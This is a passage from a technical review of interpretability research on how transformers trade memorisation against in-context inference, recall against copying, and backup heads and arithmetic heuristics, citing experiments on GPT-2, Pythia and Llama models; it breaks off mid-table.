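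This suggested that making matching easier could make copying last. In the original task, the matching image was usually a different drawing of the same character. Singh and colleagues made the two images identical, which left the stored strategy's task unchanged, and copying persisted. The same change worked in a 12-layer network, although copying had not completely disappeared by the end of the ordinary run there either.

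It is unclear how general the pattern is. Copying never emerged with 1,600 classes and 5 images each, and with feed-forward layers and 5 images per class it faded and then came back. But other simple tasks show a similar competition between mechanisms. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports that in-context learning rises and then slowly fades in a different classification task. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) splits the weights of a two-layer transformer into 28 interpretable directions and finds that learning concentrates on four of them. Three are for inference from context, and one is for a stored table of associations.

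### A contest of learning speeds

Networks switch from memorising to inference when the training data become more varied. In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) argued that this may happen because networks have too little time to memorise the data, rather than too little capacity.

Their one-layer transformer learned *K* items, each with one of two labels. Every prompt showed 100 labelled items and asked for the label of one of them. With far fewer than about 10,000 items in the training set, the network memorised and never learned to use the prompt. With far more, it learned to use the prompt and memorised little. Nguyen and Reddy explained this with a reduced model in which the feed-forward part memorises, the attention head looks up the prompt, and their logits add:

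$$p(+1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{memory}} + z_{\text{context}})}}$$

Memory and the attention head compete because both learn from the same error. Adding their outputs together would not be enough to make them compete. Once memory gets most answers right, little error is left to train the attention head, and the reverse is also true. The attention head therefore has to form before memorising is complete.

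The time it needs grows in proportion to the number of examples in the prompt, *N*, while in separate experiments memorising time grew roughly as *K* to the power 0.7. Setting the two equal gives a threshold that grows as *N* to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so doubling the number of examples should multiply the threshold by about 2.7. In the full transformer, the measured power was 1.41. The feed-forward part could memorise 50,000 items if given long enough, so its storage capacity did not set the threshold near 10,000.

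About 250 runs near the threshold used identical data and differed only in their random seed. Some learned to use the prompt fairly early, others never did, and few fell in between.

The reduced model also explains how in-context learning can fade. Once the attention head works, memorising slows by a factor of *e*^(−*w*), where *w* is the strength of the head's contribution. At *w* = 5, memorising continues at about 1/150 of its former speed. As memory improves, the head has less error left to correct, and weight decay gradually shrinks the head. This is the reverse of grokking, where weight decay removed the lookup table. But Nguyen and Reddy had to penalise the attention head more heavily than the feed-forward part to make it fade, so the outcome partly reflects their choice of penalty.

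### Four strategies for Markov chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) introduced a task closer to predicting text. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A chain with ten states is defined by a table of a hundred such probabilities. The researchers drew a fixed set of chains at random and trained a two-layer transformer to predict sequences from them. They then tested it on sequences from new chains, which are off-distribution because training used only the fixed set.

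The transformer's predictions were close to a weighted average of four strategies:

| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Infers from the prompt alone | predicts the states that have been common so far | predicts what has followed the current state so far |
| Identifies a stored chain | picks likely chains by their common states, then uses their tables | picks likely chains by their transitions, then uses their tables |

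The best strategy for new chains is to count transitions. If state 3 has occurred 20 times so far and state 7 came next on 9 of them, the estimated chance of 7 after 3 is

$$\frac{9 + 1}{20 + 10} = \frac{1}{3}$$

where the added 1 and 10 keep the estimate sensible when there are few observations. Counting needs a long sequence. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, calculate that with 128 chains, identifying the chain by its transitions comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, whereas counting needs about 10,000 to become comparable. On familiar chains, then, the memorising strategy is simply better.

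Park and colleagues fitted the weights of the four strategies to the network's predictions on familiar chains, and those weights predicted how its performance on new chains would rise and fall during training. The method can therefore predict off-distribution behaviour from in-distribution data, but only because the researchers already knew the candidate strategies and could calculate what each would do on a new chain.

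"Memorising" is a slightly awkward word for these strategies, since the network can apply its stored chains to sequences it has never seen. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, object to the word for a similar task and prefer "specialised". The strategies still fail on chains the network has not stored.

### Tracing the circuits

A good fit to the outputs doesn't prove that the network contains four mechanisms. Gibson and colleagues looked for them by ablating the connections between components one at a time and keeping those that mattered. They found a separate sparse circuit for each strategy.

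Counting transitions uses an induction head. The first attention layer records the previous state at each position, and the second averages over the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Identifying a chain by its transitions also begins with the first attention layer recording the previous state. The first feed-forward layer then encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence. This average, called a task vector, indicates which chain generated the sequence, and the second feed-forward layer combines it with the current state to predict the next one. When the researchers patched the task vector from a sequence of chain B into a sequence of chain A, the network used B's transition table to make its predictions.

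The two strategies that use only the frequencies of states have simpler circuits. In both, the first attention layer averages over the sequence. The strategy that predicts common states uses the first feed-forward layer to convert this average directly into an answer. The strategy that identifies a stored chain uses the feed-forward layers to combine the average with the current state and retrieve that chain's table.

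Circuits with the same layout can either memorise or generalise. In a reduced network with no induction head, the task-vector circuit stored individual chains when there were few of them. When there were very many chains and the vector was large enough, the same kind of circuit learned to count transitions and handled new chains well.

### Two thresholds

All the networks began by predicting common states. What came next depended on *K*, now the number of chains:

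| Number of chains | After the first stage |
|---|---|
| below about 94 | the network identifies stored chains, first by their states and then by their transitions |
| about 94 to about 7,000 | it suddenly starts to count transitions, and much later goes over to identifying stored chains |
| above about 7,000 | it keeps counting transitions |

In the middle range, the ability to handle new chains appears and later disappears while performance on familiar chains goes on improving.

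Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold with a mixture of two circuits, *a* and *b*:

$$\hat{\pi} \approx \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1 - \vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

Here *π̂* is the predicted probability of the next state, and *ϑ* is circuit *a*'s share, between 0 and 1. Training raises *ϑ* whenever *a* gives the correct state a higher probability than *b* does. The share also scales how much each circuit learns. At *ϑ* = 0.9, circuit *b* receives a tenth of the training signal it would get on its own. If the share adjusts faster than the circuits do, a small early lead grows, even for a circuit that would have ended up worse. The gate in Erickson and Kruschke's model of category learning had similar feedback, but it also changed from item to item, whereas *ϑ* is a single number that training adjusts.

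The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorising takes longer with more chains, so the lower threshold should lie where the two times are equal. To test this, the researchers slowed the learning of previous-state attention without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. They also gave the second feed-forward layer the identity of the current chain, which speeds up memorising, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first result is cleaner evidence, because the second intervention also removes part of the memorisation problem. As in Nguyen and Reddy's task, runs near the threshold had two distinct outcomes. With 94 chains, each of 64 seeds produced an induction head either early or not at all.

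The upper threshold seems to be a limit on storage. The time the network spends counting transitions before it switches to using stored chains grows steeply with the number of chains, *K*, approximately as 1/(7,000 − *K*)². By that formula, the period is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000. The 7,000 is an extrapolation, because confirming that a network never switches would require endless training. A separate extrapolation, from the fraction of chains the network had memorised, gave about 5,000.

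In the reduced network, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns task vectors into predictions cut the threshold about tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs barely changed it. Apparently, telling the chains apart was easy and storing a table for each was the limiting factor.

### A trade between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same sequence of events without reference to circuits. They treat the network as if it were a statistician weighing two hypotheses, a memorising predictor *M* that knows the training tasks and a generalising predictor *G* that knows only the distribution they came from. The network's output is again a weighted average of the two, but the weights come from Bayes' theorem. With slightly changed notation, the logarithm of the odds in favour of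 *M* after *n* training steps is

$$\eta = \gamma\, n^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta C$$

Δ*L* is how much better *M* fits the training data, and Δ*C* is how much more complex it is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, then raising the compressed size to a fitted power *β*. The weight on *M* is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*η*)).

Suppose, using invented values, that *α* is 0.5, *γ*Δ*L* is 0.02 and Δ*C* is 10. After 160,000 steps the log odds are 8 − 10 = −2, so *M* has a weight of 12%. The two predictors have equal weight at 250,000 steps, and *M* has 88% by 360,000. If Δ*C* were doubled to 20, they would not have equal weight until a million steps. The simpler predictor therefore has more weight at first and the better-fitting one has more later, after a delay that grows faster than the difference in complexity.

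Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers (*α*, *β* and *γ*) for each setting and closely predicted transformers' outputs in three kinds of task, including under conditions not used for fitting. In linear regression, the account explained 97% of the variation on average. The time before the switch grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted. But the account covers only two predictors, and the tests of its predictions used sequences from the training tasks.

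This also helps explain why the order here is the reverse of that in grokking. In modular addition, both routes fit the training pairs perfectly, so training could favour one over the other only because it needed less weight. With Markov chains, stored knowledge fits the training data better than inference does, so long training favours it even though it needs more weight.

### Which observations would separate the accounts

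Both accounts allow a model to generalise first and memorise later, and both describe its output as a weighted average. In the learning-speed account, the weights depend on which circuit learns faster, whereas in the rational account they depend on fit, complexity and the amount of training.

Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of one circuit without changing the fit or compressed size of either strategy, and the threshold moved. This favours the learning-speed account for the lower threshold. A defender of the rational account could reply that it allows *α*, *β* and *γ* to depend on how the network learns, but the account would then need refitting after each such intervention and could not have predicted the result.

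The split between random seeds supports the same conclusion. The rational formula gives one weight for each combination of tasks and training steps, so runs at the threshold should mostly show similar mixtures. But the weight changes steeply there, so small differences between runs could still produce what looks like a split. It would be useful to measure whether individual runs near the threshold settle into mixtures or go to opposite extremes, and whether they stay there with more training.

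Changing the order of the training data would provide another test. The rational formula depends on the total amount of training, so reordering the same examples should not matter. If an early lead determines which mechanism prevails, training on a handful of chains for the first few thousand steps could prevent an induction head from forming later. Singh and colleagues ran a similar experiment, first training a network on data that only the stored strategy could solve. When they switched to ordinary data late enough, copying never emerged. But the total amount of training had also changed, and after that much training the rational account would favour stored knowledge too.

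Network size is less useful for telling them apart. Park and colleagues found that a transformer with an embedding four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it began to count transitions, which they attribute to wider networks memorising faster. Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers with wider feed-forward layers memorised more, and fitted this effect as a smaller penalty on complexity.

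A third possibility is that the amount of data determines when the late switch happens. Cagnetta and Christensen studied documents whose words come from one of many topics, each with its own word frequencies. They proved that even an ideal learner cannot make good use of stored topics until the training words outnumber the frequencies to be estimated. With 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words, this takes about 512 × 32 / 128 = 128 documents. The amount of data needed for inference from the prompt does not depend on the number of topics, so with enough topics this inference becomes available first. Transformers matched both predictions, which used no fitted constants.

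Under this theory, the amount of data needed for the switch is proportional to the number of topics. Wurgaft and colleagues found that training time in the same task grew faster than proportionally with the number of topics. The results are compatible because Cagnetta and Christensen limited the number of documents and chose the best training settings for each case, while Wurgaft and colleagues drew new sequences at every step. Varying the number of documents and the number of steps independently would show how much of the delay comes from missing information and how much from slow learning.

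## Recall, copying and backup components in pretrained language models

Researchers who train small transformers can decide how much there is to memorise, but a pretrained language model learns from an enormous amount of text, and nobody has a full list of the facts it has stored. Researchers can still create a conflict input, where recall and copying give different answers, by putting a false statement in the prompt. If the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, the model can copy "London" from the prompt or recall "Warsaw" from its weights. The two routes usually agree because most text gets such facts right.

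### Recalled facts against stated ones

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built 62,992 prompts by pairing about 250 countries and territories with other places' capitals. They then looked for attention heads that affect whether the model answers with the memorised capital or the one stated in the prompt, by calculating how much each head's output raises the memorised capital's logit relative to the stated one's.

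In Pythia-1.4b, one head in layer 15 consistently favoured the memorised capital. When Yu and colleagues multiplied its output by −0.7, the share of answers that gave the stated city rose from 26% to 86%, and the share that gave the memorised capital fell from 43% to 4%. This doesn't show that the head normally determines the answer, because a negative multiplier reverses the head's influence instead of just removing it. The head then suppresses the memorised capital, which it never did in the original model.

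Shifting answers towards the memorised ones was harder, and strengthening the same head raised their share only to 50%. The head seems to deal with geography rather than facts in general, since the words it promotes most strongly are largely geographical. When the researchers used the same multiplier on CounterFact, a collection of facts on many subjects, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer stated answers and more that were neither.

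In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used facts from CounterFact in prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They kept only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights, still repeated the false statement on 96% of 10,000 prompts. Two attention heads near the end of the network supplied about 70% of the heads' total contribution towards the true answer. Ablating both cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

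These two heads attend mainly to the false word in the prompt and lower its logit rather than raising the logit of the true answer, so their effect is not evidence that they recall facts. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, GPT-2 gave the true answer about half the time. In Pythia-6.9b, the same change to three heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 50%.

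### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

A head that lowers the logit of a false word might suppress falsehoods specifically, or it might suppress copying of anything in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the earlier experiments, then tested the two explanations by replacing the false statements with true ones. Strengthening the heads made the models worse at repeating the true statements, as expected if the heads suppress copying but not if they suppress only falsehoods. With the heads' attention multiplied by ten, both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9b gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, even though it was in the prompt.

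Campregher and colleagues also noticed that 62% of the GPT-2 prompts contain the true answer in their subject. For example, a sentence about who developed the Apple A5 chip contains "Apple". With the heads' attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. By these figures, the model could have copied roughly five in six of its true answers from the subject.

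On the prompts without such a hint, GPT-2 gave neither the true answer nor the false one 45% of the time, even though it had completed all of these sentences correctly when no false statement came first. Stopping the copying therefore did not reliably bring back the recalled fact. Pythia-6.9b did somewhat better, and its share of true answers on these prompts rose from about 30% to about 40%.

The fall from 4.13% to 0.65% is therefore better evidence that the two heads suppress copying than that they store facts. Ablating heads that suppress copying strengthens the copied word, so the recalled fact outranks it less often even if the recall route is undamaged. In this respect, ablating the two heads resembles changing a gate.

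The strength of copying also depends on wording. GPT-2 gave the true answer on 4% of the prompts when the false statement had the same form as the sentence to complete, and on 22% when the false statement had a form such as "Consider X. It was developed by Y", with no intervention. This makes sense if induction heads do much of the copying, since the change of form leaves them less text to match.

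A head's role can also change from one subject to another. One head in layer 24 of Pythia-6.9b favoured the false word when the answer was a place and the true word when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which heads that favour the prompt and heads that favour memory could swap roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore unlikely to control reliably whether a model uses its memory or its prompt.

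Models often copy from the prompt in more recent work too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single source in the prompt between 94% and 100% of the time. However, Yu and colleagues found that larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, recalled memorised capitals more often than smaller ones did, especially for countries that appeared often in the training text. Whether copying or recall governs the answer seems to depend on the model, the fact and the form of the prompt, so a percentage measured on one set of conflict prompts is a poor guide to results on another.

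### Token heads and concept heads

Copying can itself involve two routes. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for both in four language models with roughly 7 or 8 billion weights each. Ordinary induction heads, which they call token induction heads, copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy a whole word or name, even if it consists of several tokens.

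To find the concept heads, they used words such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". One prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by "w", so the next token should be "ax". A second prompt replaces the whole first half with different random tokens, so there is no "waxwing" to copy.

For each head, the researchers took its output in the first prompt at the last random token before the second "w". They patched that output into the same position in the second prompt and measured how much more probable "ax" became. The head's concept score is the average increase over 1,024 names and other phrases:

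$$\text{concept score} = \text{average of } \left[P(c_2 \text{ with the patch}) - P(c_2 \text{ without it})\right]$$

Here *c*₂ is the second token of the word. At the patched position, the next token to copy is "w", so a head that copies single tokens should not promote "ax". A head that makes "ax" more probable one step later is probably copying the whole word. The token score replaces the word with random tokens and measures the increase in probability for the first one.

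Few heads scored highly on both measures, and the attention patterns fitted this division. When the next word was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attended to "window" while concept heads attended to "ane", the point at which the model has processed the whole word. But no single head had much effect. In Llama-2-7b, the best concept head raised the probability of the second token by only about 0.1 percentage points, roughly ten times the effect of the next best. The scores are mainly useful for ranking heads, and the stronger evidence comes from ablating many of them together.

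### What each set of heads is needed for

For the ablations, each prompt listed ten words and then began a second list with the corresponding answers, leaving the tenth answer for the model to supply. The answers could be English translations of foreign words, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. In one version, the "words" were random tokens. The researchers ablated the highest-scoring heads of one kind at a time. Llama-2-7b gave the clearest results:

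| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | little change | fails |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | impaired | little change |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Capitalising English words | little change | little change |

The first two rows form a double dissociation. Nonsense has no meaning for the concept heads to carry, so only the token heads can copy it. Translating "chiens" as "dogs" requires the concept heads, because copying the tokens would only reproduce the French word. Either set can copy an English word, so when judged by accuracy they form an OR gate for ordinary copying, and ablating one set at a time makes both look unnecessary.

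When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token heads and asked the models to copy a sentence, the models paraphrased it instead. Llama-2-7b changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", and moved other phrases around. Llama-3-8b turned a four-line Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression, but the other models' versions of the code were wrong. The concept heads seem to preserve much of a passage's meaning but not its exact wording, which an ordinary accuracy score for word lists would not reveal.

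Translation also needs heads that carry the task itself, such as "answer in English". Ablating either these heads or the concept heads impairs translation, so ablation cannot show that the two sets do different jobs, but patching can. The researchers took the concept heads' output from a prompt that translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and patched it into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7b then tended to give the Chinese word for "child". When they instead patched the task heads' output from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. Patching the task heads had a weaker effect for some other language pairs.

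### Where the two routes overlap

The division was less clear in the other models, especially Pythia-6.9b. Ablating its token heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms as well as nonsense copying, although the model still copied and capitalised English words well. Its paraphrases were also much poorer. When the researchers ablated only 16 heads, it again copied fairly faithfully. They had no good explanation, but suggest that the two routes may be partly fused because Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, whereas the other models trained on at least 2 trillion.

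Some evidence from training fits this suggestion. In OLMo-2-7b, several of the strongest concept heads had behaved like token heads earlier in training, so the routes may separate gradually. But ablating OLMo-2's concept heads also impaired nonsense copying, even though the model trained on 4 trillion tokens, so more training does not guarantee a clean separation. Comparing models that differ only in training length would help, because these four also differ in design and data.

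The word-list task may also make copying look more robust than it is, since the prompt already contains nine of the ten answers. When the models had to write out a whole list with 32 token heads ablated, Llama-3-8b copied the words but left out the numbers. Llama-2-7b wrote sentences that used some of the words, and OLMo-2 and Pythia copied none.

### How far the comparison with dyslexia holds

Feucht and colleagues compare models without token heads to people with deep dyslexia, such as the patient who read "canary" as "parrot". In both cases, damage seems to remove the route that handles the smaller parts of a word but spare the one that works through meaning. Neither the models nor people with deep dyslexia can handle nonsense strings.

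The comparison with deep dyslexia is weaker for real words. People with the condition misread single words, but the ablated Llama-2 copied single English words from a list almost as well as before the ablation. It changed the wording mainly when it copied whole sentences. Its scores on the lists are closer to those of WB, who could read most real words but not nonwords.

Exact copying, like word repetition, has no exception words on which the two routes disagree. The experiment can therefore show only that either route is enough, not which one governs ordinary copying. Testing that would require inputs on which the two routes favour different tokens, such as a well-known name with an unusual spelling that the model must reproduce.

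The models allow tests that neuropsychologists cannot run on patients. Researchers can ablate one set of heads, restore it and ablate another in the same model, and they can patch a meaning from one prompt into another. These interventions are the main reason to think that the two sets of heads do different things, rather than the resemblance to dyslexia. One ablation result follows partly from how the researchers chose the heads. They selected token heads for copying random tokens, then showed that the model needs those heads to copy random tokens. The effects on translation and synonyms are more informative because the researchers used neither task to select the heads.

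### Backup heads and self-repair

Ordinary copying survives each ablation because two routes already work beforehand. In other cases, a backup component preserves the behaviour, contributing much less until another component fails. Researchers use the term self-repair when later parts of a network compensate for an ablation.

The best-known example is in GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads, known as name movers, copy that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 2.57 on average. Ablating all three name movers reduces this lead only to 2.29. At these average leads, the right name is about 13 times as probable as the wrong one before ablation and about 10 times as probable after it.

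Eight backup heads make up for much of the loss. Their direct contribution to the lead rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers are ablated. This happens within the same run, without any change to the weights, because the ablation changes the residual stream that the backup heads read.

To check that the extra contribution matters, the researchers ablated the name movers again while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The lead fell by a further 0.57. An experimenter who didn't hold the backups fixed could easily conclude that the name movers hardly matter, although they contribute a good deal in the intact model.

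Self-repair has causes besides backup heads. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, so if an ablation makes the stream smaller, the rescaling can enlarge what remains. Heads that suppress copying also contribute. When the name movers stop promoting a name, these heads have less to suppress, and the weaker suppression offsets part of the loss.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from such counterweights, which already oppose the main heads in the intact model, and not from backups that become active after ablation. In the name task, all seven heads that followed the paper's proposed rule were counterweights. This need not contradict the findings about the eight backups, since GPT-2 seems to have both kinds of head. The backups' combined contribution was already positive in the intact model and roughly tripled after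 ablation, which we would not expect if they had merely stopped opposing the right name.

### Finding backups by conditional co-ablation

If a backup does almost nothing in the intact model, ablating it alone will not reveal it. Gong and colleagues prove that, in some networks, a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activity and the same effect when ablated, and small changes to either affect the output equally. No score based only on these measurements could tell them apart.

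Their method, conditional co-ablation, ablates each candidate twice, once with the main heads working and once with them removed. The score is the difference between the two effects:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \text{ ablated, main heads removed}) - E(u \text{ ablated, main heads working})$$

where *u* is the candidate and *E* is the size of the change that ablating it makes to the model's output. Suppose that ablating a backup has an effect of 0.1 in the intact model and 0.9 once the main heads are gone. Its score is 0.8. A head with an effect of 1.5 in both conditions gets 0, and so does a head with no effect in either, because neither has become more important. A counterweight should get a negative score, since it has less to oppose once the main heads are gone.

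Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name task, for which earlier research had identified the eight backups. Excluding the three name movers left 141 heads in GPT-2 small to rank. They measured the rankings by AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one averages 0.5.

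| Scoring method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best other score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Best score with the name movers removed | 0.767 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Pairing each of the 8 backup heads with each of the 133 other heads gives 1,064 pairs. Ordinary ablation ranks the backup higher in about 642 of them (AUC 0.603), and conditional co-ablation does so in about 1,001 (AUC 0.941). With so few backups, a ranking can have a high AUC and still place other heads near the top. If we go down the conditional co-ablation ranking and, at each backup, calculate the share of heads up to that point that are backups, the average share is only about 56%. For the best score from the intact model, it is about 10%.

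The comparison between the two conditions seems to matter more than the details of the score. A gradient-based method, which estimates the effects of ablations without performing each one, reached 0.938 when it compared the same two conditions. Which heads are removed also matters. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, so general damage does not reveal the backups.

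The name task favours this method, though, because earlier researchers recognised the backups partly by how they responded when the name movers were removed, and the method looks for such a response. It also requires knowing the main heads in advance. For other mechanisms, Gong and colleagues measured each head's role in self-repair by freezing that head after the ablation. The method's scores agreed with this measure in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

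In eight other models, conditional co-ablation was used to choose heads that would complete a partial account of copying. The chosen heads did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the next strongest induction heads in only five. The evidence that the method can find backups in general is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it can find them in GPT-2.

### Transplanting a message

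When a model has two routes for a task, one may do nothing until the other fails, or both may be active all along. Ablation often cannot distinguish these cases, because in both the model can still do the task without one route. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) addressed this by replacing the information a route carries instead of removing it.

One small language model, with 6.9 million weights, has modules that communicate through a shared channel called a workspace. A holder module reads who holds each object, and a location module reads where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine the two. The holder module could send a person's name, which the location module then looks up. If the holder module could also read the locations, it could work out the answer and send that instead.

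Suppose that in one input Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu transplant the holder module's message from the second input into the run on the first. This is a form of activation patching, and they choose the inputs so that each explanation predicts a different answer:

| What the location module does with the message | Answer |
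|---|---|
| Ignores it | room |
| Passes on the answer it contains | kitchen |
| Looks up the person in its own memory | hospital |

Many patching experiments would use a second input that differs only in who has the football. Bill would then be in the hospital in both inputs, so passing on the answer and looking it up would give the same result. He and Wu demonstrated the problem with two models that differed only in their training data. Both answered nearly every question correctly and did badly without the workspace. The usual patch also changed both in the same way. With three possible answers, one model passed on the answer and the other looked up the person, each in all 512 cases.

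In four versions of the main model, where neither module can read the other's facts, the transplant produced the looked-up answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it. Zeroing the workspace also cut accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points. Both tests showed that the model depended on the workspace when it was the only channel between the modules.

### A replaceable route that is still in use

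He and Wu then added a second route between the two modules. During training, they set the workspace to zero on a random half of the examples, so the model had to learn to manage without it. The two models they trained this way were less accurate than the main ones. Each faced 512 questions:

| Correct answers out of 512 | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 364 | 363 |
| Workspace zeroed | 342 | 357 |
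| Second route zeroed | 363 | 366 |
| Both zeroed | 120 | 147 |

Zeroing the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 in one model and 6 in the other, and zeroing the second route made almost no difference. Removing both lowered the number by more than 200 in each model. As in ordinary copying, either route could largely compensate for the loss of the other.

By contrast, when the researchers transplanted a message from another input into the workspace, 76 answers in the first model and 134 in the second changed to the one predicted by looking up the new person. Random changes of the same size to the message produced that answer only 3 and 2 times, respectively. The models were therefore using the workspace, even though it was replaceable. If it had been a dormant backup, its contents should have made little difference while the other route was available.

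As in the modular addition example, patching can reveal a route that ablation misses. The transplant creates a conflict because the workspace then points to Bill while the second route still points to Jeff. The single transplanted message determined the answer in about 15% of cases in one model and 26% in the other. Transplanting messages through the second route alone changed 171 answers in the first model and 123 in the second in the same way, so both routes influenced the output.

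Zeroing the workspace caused only small losses partly because He and Wu had trained these models with it zeroed on half of their examples, so the models had learned to work without it. When the researchers instead filled the workspace with content from unrelated inputs, the models lost 96 and 84 correct answers. This ablation shows that the workspace mattered, although some of the loss may come from adding misleading information and not just from removing the right information.

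The models also did not develop two useful routes on their own. When He and Wu started the second route at zero and left the workspace on throughout training, the models hardly used the second route. This experiment shows that a model can use a route that is also replaceable, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary language models.

He and Wu also tried a transplant in the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first answered a question about ownership with a person's name, then had to find that person's locker code in a table. Preventing it from reading the name in its earlier answer reduced correct answers from 100 to 69 out of 128, so it could often find the code in some other way. Transplanting a different name into that answer changed 72 of the 128 outputs and raised the number giving the new person's code from 12 to 71.

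## Arithmetic and reasoning in pretrained language models

A pretrained model that completes "226 − 68 =" might recall a stored answer, carry out the subtraction, or combine partial rules that each narrow the answer down. The small networks trained on modular addition learned one compact formula, but they had only one task to learn. In language models, researchers have found many neurons that each respond to a simple feature of the numbers, but disagree about whether these neurons together implement an algorithm. Other researchers have looked beyond arithmetic for a general division between memory and reasoning. Few of them used conflict inputs, so it is often unclear whether they found two routes for one task or two kinds of task.

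### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four pretrained models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Their main model, Llama3-8B, reads and writes each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step. Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to compute the answers.

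One neuron activates on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond, for example, when the first number is even or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Nikankin and colleagues call each such rule a heuristic and the collection a "bag of heuristics".

A few rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. For 226 − 68, a rule that the result lies between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. A neuron for results ending in 8 would leave three of them, and one for results between 155 and 165 would leave only 158. The model has stored these rules, but each also applies to problems it has never seen, so this route is neither memorising nor algorithmic in the usual sense.

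The researchers could assign 91% of the most important neurons to types of heuristic. Ablating all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model still solved many of these problems because several heuristics support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics fitted the problem brought accuracy close to zero, while ablating random heuristic neurons lowered it much less. This held at every stage of training they examined, so they found no sign that a different mechanism had come first. But the model could already do arithmetic well at the earliest stage they examined.

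The problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but together these neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly. Its mistakes therefore did not seem to come from a shortage of rules. Nikankin and colleagues located the circuit using only problems that the model solved correctly, with numbers in the familiar range, so their results explain how it solves ordinary problems but not what it would do with much longer numbers.

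### Fragments of a digit-by-digit procedure

A neuron that follows a narrow rule can still be part of a general procedure, as in the networks trained on modular addition. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) suggest that many heuristic neurons are likewise parts of larger circuits, with one circuit for each digit of the answer.

They gave models three-digit sums that needed no carrying and looked for neurons whose activity best distinguished the possible additions in one digit position. They then patched these neurons from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units circuit handles only the last digit, patching it from the second sum into the first should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, patching one digit at a time gave these results:

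| Digit patched | Rise in the probability of the intended answer | Model's answer changed to the intended one |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 31 points | 51% |
| Tens | 23 points | 33% |
| Hundreds | 46 points | 68.5% |

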